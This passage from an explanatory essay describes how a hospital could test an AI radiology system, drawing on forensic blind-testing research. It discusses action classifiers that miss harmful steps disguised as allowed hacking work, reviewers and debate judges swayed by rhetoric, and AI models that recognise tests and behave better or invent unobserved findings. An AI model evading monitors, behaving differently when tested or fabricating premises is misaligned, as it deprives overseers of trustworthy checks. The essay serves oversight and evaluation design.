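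Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, already has a simple version of this in its auto mode, where a classifier checks proposed actions and can block them. After three blocks in a row, the tool asks the user whether to approve the action. According to Anthropic, this classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. The research model's incident looked much like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier was instructed to allow. Asking a person to review blocked actions doesn't help with harmful actions that the classifier allows.

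### Human reviewers can be swayed too

People who review AI output face many of the same problems. Anthropic's staff initially accepted the descriptions of Claude's beliefs in its traces. Stewart and Kukucka tested how other details affect people who review a computer's suggestions. They gave members of the public two simulated face searches online and analysed 149 people's answers. In each search, participants compared a photograph of a criminal with three candidates that facial recognition software had supposedly found. All the candidates were presumably innocent.

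In one search, each candidate came with a similarity score from the software, and in the other, with a biographical detail. The researchers assigned the scores and details at random.

| Detail shown with the candidate | Average similarity rating, 1 to 7 | Share of those who chose a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Software score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Software score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Software score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
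| Past convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| Military service | 3.14 | 22.6% |
| In prison when the crime took place | 3.22 | 26.2% |

The software's scores changed how similar the faces seemed but not whom people chose. Past convictions had a large effect on the choice, though the overall effect of biographical details on the similarity ratings narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.058$). The two searches also used faces of different races, so the experiment can't show whether biographical details are more persuasive than scores.

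More than a quarter of those who chose someone in the second search chose the man who was supposedly in prison at the time. Many participants probably weren't reading closely, since only 14% made fewer than two errors on a six-item attention check. Stewart and Kukucka reasonably argue that inattention would have weakened the effects, but professional examiners tend to be more cautious than novices, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to them. The experiment also can't show how the details affect correct identifications, because the real criminal was never among the candidates.

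The researchers suggest hiding scores until the reviewer has recorded a decision, documenting any later change, and having a colleague verify the decision blind. A radiologist could record her reading of a film before she sees the AI system's report or its stated confidence. But if she did this for every film, the system would save her little time. The hospital could reserve these independent readings for a random sample and for films on which the automated reviewers disagree, mixed together so that she doesn't know which are in dispute.

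Having two AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a person is another way to expose a bad argument. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric could distort the result. They generated 68 debates about who was guilty in four detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, technical jargon, faulty logic or repeated appeals to an early claim, while the other side's speeches stayed the same. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

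The rhetoric moved verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less influence. Still, the chance to reply didn't fully protect the other side.

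Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the correct answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Differences between the stories, rather than speaking order, could explain some or all of this gap, because the correct side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two.

People who correctly identified the side using the rhetoric were less likely than the others to vote for it (48% compared with 63%). But participants identified the side after giving their verdict, and some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it, so this doesn't show that spotting rhetoric protects a judge.

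Among those who explained their verdict, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. They may simply have been better judges, or had a story with clearer evidence. Participants saw only what the debaters chose to tell them, so none could check the original story. A radiologist reviewing an AI system's report, however, can look at the film, and should do so before reading anyone's argument about it.

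## Testing the pipeline with cases whose answers are known

A hospital can't tell from its ordinary cases whether these safeguards work, because it never learns the right answer to many of them. Forensic laboratories have the same problem. Some mix made-up cases into their normal work, and researchers have proposed that real cases include added samples that can't be the right answer.

### Made-up cases in Houston

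Accredited forensic laboratories have to test their staff, but examiners usually know when they are being tested. In *Latent Print Proficiency Testing*, Gardner, Kelley and Pan found that fingerprint tests used clear prints and that examiners thought the tests were fairly easy. They also found that examiners may behave differently in tests than in casework.

A blind proficiency test looks like an ordinary case. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a programme that the Houston Forensic Science Center began in 2015. It cites a 1977 study in which laboratories made more false positive and more false negative errors on blind samples than on samples they knew were tests.

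Quality staff who work outside the laboratory's sections prepare the cases. They invent names, choose addresses from online maps and send the evidence through the police property room. For a drink-driving case, they buy blood with a known alcohol level. For fingerprints, they use prints from volunteers whose records are in the local database under false names. By 2018 they were aiming for these cases to make up 5% of the laboratory's casework.

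By the end of that year, analysts had completed 901 of these cases, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 as tests. Neat handwriting gave some away, so the quality staff began writing with their other hand. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. Another said a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly guessed that it was a test, although she had never examined it before. Anyone who spots a test gets a gift card and explains what gave it away, while anyone who guesses wrong pays a dollar.

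If a database search fails to list the person who left a print and the examiner reports no match, the case still counts as "satisfactory", even though the laboratory didn't find the right answer. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025) covers 376 prints from 144 Houston cases. Examiners made no false matches, and missed only two true ones when the search had listed the right person. But they reported no match for 41% of the prints even though the source was in the database. The search software seems to have been the main cause, since it put the right person in its top ten only 41.7% of the time, a problem that testing the examiners alone would not have revealed.

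The firearms results have a similar limitation. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 cases with 558 judgments that could be checked. Examiners never wrongly linked two items to one gun or wrongly ruled out a link. However, 40.3% of the judgments were "inconclusive", rising to 74% when the items came from different guns. The laboratory had made many of the comparisons difficult on purpose. It doesn't count "inconclusive" as an error, so an examiner who gave that answer every time would also have a perfect record.

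These results measure the laboratory's performance, so they don't show how much any one safeguard contributes. Only blind re-examination has anything close to a comparison. Hundl and colleagues report eight disagreements in 40 firearms cases where the second examiner couldn't see the first one's conclusions. In the made-up firearms cases, where the second examiner could normally see them, Neuman and colleagues found only one documented disagreement among at least 26 cases from 2018 to mid-2021. This fits the idea that seeing a colleague's answer encourages agreement, but the two groups of cases differed in other ways.

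### Evidence line-ups

An evidence line-up places the suspect's print among fillers, which are prints from people who can't have left the crime-scene print. An examiner who has heard about a confession may expect a match, but she doesn't know which print is the suspect's. If expectation alone leads her to choose one of four prints, she will pick a filler three times in four, and each time the laboratory will know she made a mistake.

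*Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* reports two experiments in which line-ups reduced the effect of suggestive information and protected innocent suspects. The second experiment suggests that a laboratory could save effort by using line-ups only when a second person verifies a result.

Line-ups also have drawbacks. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) tested 347 undergraduates and 105 forensic science students. Some compared each crime-scene print with one suspect's print, and others compared it with a line-up of four prints.

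| | Undergraduates, one print | Undergraduates, line-up | Forensic students, one print | Forensic students, line-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspect: matched the suspect | 67.7% | 38.5% | 66.5% | 44.9% |
| Innocent suspect: matched the suspect | 35.7% | 13.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% |
| Innocent suspect: matched a filler | – | 60.1% | – | 53.1% |
| Innocent suspect: answered "no match" | 64.3% | 26.7% | 70.1% | 37.2% |

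When the suspect was innocent, undergraduates declared a false match 73% of the time with a line-up and 36% without one, so the line-up didn't make them more careful. Innocent suspects were safer with the line-up only because most of the false matches were to fillers. As a result, a match to the suspect became stronger evidence of guilt, but "no match" became weaker evidence of innocence.

Participants learned of their mistake each time they chose a filler, which should have taught them caution. They were nevertheless more overconfident about their matches than people who saw one print. The likely reason is that the task was harder. (A programming error also gave the two groups of undergraduates slightly different instructions for rating their confidence.)

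*The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions* tested 43 experienced examiners, who responded differently from the students. With line-ups, the examiners made fewer correct identifications and more inconclusive judgments. Errors were rare, but line-ups occasionally exposed some that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The students had no "inconclusive" option, which may partly explain why they chose fillers so often.

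*Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* discusses another proposal, which is to give the examiner two separate pairs of prints, one from the case and one made up, without telling her which is which. The laboratory can then check her answer on the made-up pair. This wouldn't make the real comparison harder, but nobody has tested it yet. A hospital's program could likewise send the film reader a made-up case alongside each real one.

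### Equivalent tests for models

The hospital can create test cases by changing one thing in a case whose answer it already knows.

| Test | What changes | Correct response | Tried on models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input | The program removes the film but leaves the request | The system reports that the film is missing | Yes, by Asadi and colleagues |
| Swapped input | The program attaches another patient's film | The findings fit the new film, and the system points out any conflict with the request | Yes, by Miah and colleagues and, with heart tracings, by Liang and colleagues |
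| False statement about the setting | The request promises that a radiologist will check the report, but the case record shows that nobody will | The findings stay the same, and the system points out the conflict | Similar tests exist for hacking tasks, including Anthropic's |
| Irrelevant detail | One of two identical cases includes the consultant's opinion | The findings stay the same | Yes, with loan and job applications |
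| Six films | Another model has to match the stored description to the right film | It picks the right film | No, this is a proposal |

Each altered case needs an unaltered version for comparison. Without it, the hospital can't tell whether the safeguard failed or the system couldn't read the film. Guo and colleagues took this precaution when they erased parts of photographs. They also had people check every edited image.

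The hospital should also run the cases with each safeguard switched on and off, which Houston can't easily do with human examiners.

The six-film test reverses the evidence line-up. The film reader describes a film, and the program saves the description. In a fresh call, a second model then receives the description and six films, and has to choose the film described. If the film reader invented the description, the second model will choose correctly about one time in six.

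The second model will also make mistakes when the description is good. The hospital can measure this by giving it descriptions that radiologists wrote. Let $m$ be the share that it matches correctly with those descriptions, and $a$ the share with the film reader's. If each of the film reader's descriptions is either as useful as a radiologist's or no use at all, the useful share $g$ is

$$g = \frac{a - 1/6}{m - 1/6}$$

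With $m = 90\%$ and $a = 75\%$, about 80% of the descriptions contain real information about the film, and the remaining 20% are worth examining more closely.

The fillers have to match everything in the request. If the request is for an 80-year-old woman and the other five films show young men, the film reader could invent a description of a typical 80-year-old's chest and the second model would still choose correctly. The program should also cover any names or dates printed on the films. Even then, the test checks the description as a whole, so a description with one invented detail among several accurate ones would probably pass.

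A variation could show whether the referral letter influences the description. Suppose the film is clear but the letter suggests pneumonia at the base of the left lung, and the hospital includes a filler that shows pneumonia there. If the second model chooses this filler more often when the film reader has seen the letter than when it hasn't, the letter has changed the description. A confession can lead an examiner to pick a filler in the same way.

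### Removing questions that don't need the image

A test of whether a system uses the film is worthless if the system can find the answer elsewhere. Asadi and colleagues developed a method called B-Clean to remove such questions from existing benchmarks:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without the images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
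3. If desired, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the removed ones, and also remove whatever it can answer.
4. Run the models on the remaining questions, this time with the images.

They applied this to three benchmarks with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, skipping the optional third step. It removed 74% to 77% of the questions. MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, was left with 240. The table shows the models' accuracy with images.

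| | MicroVQA, all questions | MicroVQA, cleaned | MMMU-Pro, all questions | MMMU-Pro, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 15.4% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 22.1% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

GPT-5.1's score fell sharply, to 15.4%. By these figures, it answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with the images, and B-Clean removed all but 37 of those. Random guessing would score about 20%, so the 15.4% can't simply measure how well the model reads microscope images.

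The cleaning helps to explain the low score. It removed every question that GPT-5.1 had answered correctly without the image, so if the model ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers, it would score zero on the rest. Its score suggests that it often repeated its wrong answers even when given the images. The remaining questions may also have been harder. Cleaning doesn't always lower scores sharply, since scores on MMMU-Pro, a college-level test, changed little.

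The share of questions removed is also hard to interpret. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%, of the questions. B-Clean would remove those questions even if their wording gave no clue to the answer. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning. Cleaning changed the order of the models on two of the three benchmarks.

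A hospital could clean its own test set in this way, but should keep the original too. A system that isn't given the film will often guess that the chest is normal, so cleaning would remove most of the normal films. The hospital could use the cleaned set to help check whether the system uses the film, and the full set to measure how often it is right.

### What to measure

The hospital needs at least four measures, because a system can do well on any one of them by doing badly on another.

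The **rate of unobserved premises** is the share of cases in which the trace contains at least one. Because the rate is based on cases instead of claims, a trace with one invented premise counts toward it however many true statements the trace also contains.

The **change under irrelevant context** has to allow for random variation between runs. Let $y_0$ and $y_0'$ be the answers from two runs of the same case, and $y_1$ the answer after the program adds an irrelevant detail. The measure is

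$$C = P(y_1 \neq y_0) - P(y_0' \neq y_0)$$

If the consultant's opinion changes 12% of answers and a simple rerun changes 5%, $C$ is 7 percentage points. The hospital should also record whether the changed answers moved towards the opinion.

**Accuracy** is the share of answers that are correct. The hospital should report it separately for patients with and without the disease. A **wrongful refusal** is an answer of "cannot assess" for a usable film.

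The table shows how three useless systems would score if 10% of patients had pneumonia and the consultant was right 85% of the time.

| System | Cases with an unobserved premise | Change under irrelevant context | Accuracy | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "cannot assess" | 0% | 0 | No answers to score | 100% |
| Always reports clear lungs without using the film | 100% | 0 | 90% | 0% |
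| Invents findings that fit the consultant's opinion | 100% | Large | 85% | 0% |

The second system has the best accuracy but misses every case of pneumonia.

### How many test cases

A run of successes can leave a lot of doubt. If a system fails in a share $p$ of cases, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

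$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 tests and no failures, $p$ is 0.99%, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A hospital that reads 100,000 films a year could still have nearly 1,000 failures. A single failure in the 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests with no failures.

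The tests also have to be independent. Thirty films with ten wordings of the request make 300 runs, but if the system fails on a film whatever the wording, the hospital has in effect run only 30 tests, and the limit is about 10%.

Houston's firearms examiners made no false identifications in 143 comparisons of items from different guns. The comparisons weren't independent, because they came from at most 51 cases and the same bullet could appear in several comparisons. If they had been independent, the result would put the error rate below about 2%. With 51 independent tests, the limit would be nearly 6%. In 2018 the laboratory planned one made-up firearms case a month, and at that rate it would need 25 years to reach 300 cases.

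A model can get through 300 cases far faster than people can, so a hospital's main cost is finding films with reliable answers. Houston's main costs were staff time and blood samples, which came to $28,901 in 2018. Hundl and colleagues think a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time employees.

### Good results that mislead

A system may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Newer Claude models already suspect tests much more often than Mythos 5 did. Naming the test can also raise a model's score. When Asadi and colleagues named the benchmark in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly without the images, probably because it had learned patterns in public test sets.

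Houston's approach is a good model for the hospital, which should copy the format of real requests, including their abbreviations and typing errors, and scatter the tests through the normal workload. It can check the tests by asking a separate model to tell real cases from made-up ones in an equal mix. If that model is right much more than half the time, the made-up cases are recognizable. The hospital must also keep test reports out of real patients' records, as Houston kept its made-up prints out of the state and national databases.

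Test cases may be easier or harder than real ones. Houston's firearms test cases were deliberately difficult, so Neuman and colleagues warn that the 40% rate of inconclusive judgments may not hold in real cases. A hospital should use a random sample of ordinary films to estimate how often the system fails, and a separate set of difficult ones to find out what makes it fail.

The expected answer may be wrong. In one Houston test, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine. The analyst was correct, because the quality staff had contaminated the sample. A less obvious error can arise with X-rays if the radiologists who supplied the answers had read the referral letters. The letters may have biased them too, and a system that follows the consultant would then look accurate. The answers should come from later tests, such as a CT scan, or from radiologists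 who haven't seen the letters.

A model that grades the results may share the system's faults. GPT-5 was both a subject and the judge in the mirage tests by Asadi and colleagues. This probably did little harm, because the judge's task was simple. It would matter more if the judge had to decide whether a film showed a shadow.

People should therefore check a random sample of the grader's decisions, including cases that it passed. Suppose this check shows that the grader catches only 60% of unobserved premises. If the grader then finds none in 300 cases, the upper limit on the true rate is about 1.7%, not 1%.

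Finally, a stable answer may be wrong. If the system misses the same four of ten pneumonias with and without the consultant's opinion, the irrelevant context has no measured effect, and the mistakes show up only when the system's answers are compared with the known ones.
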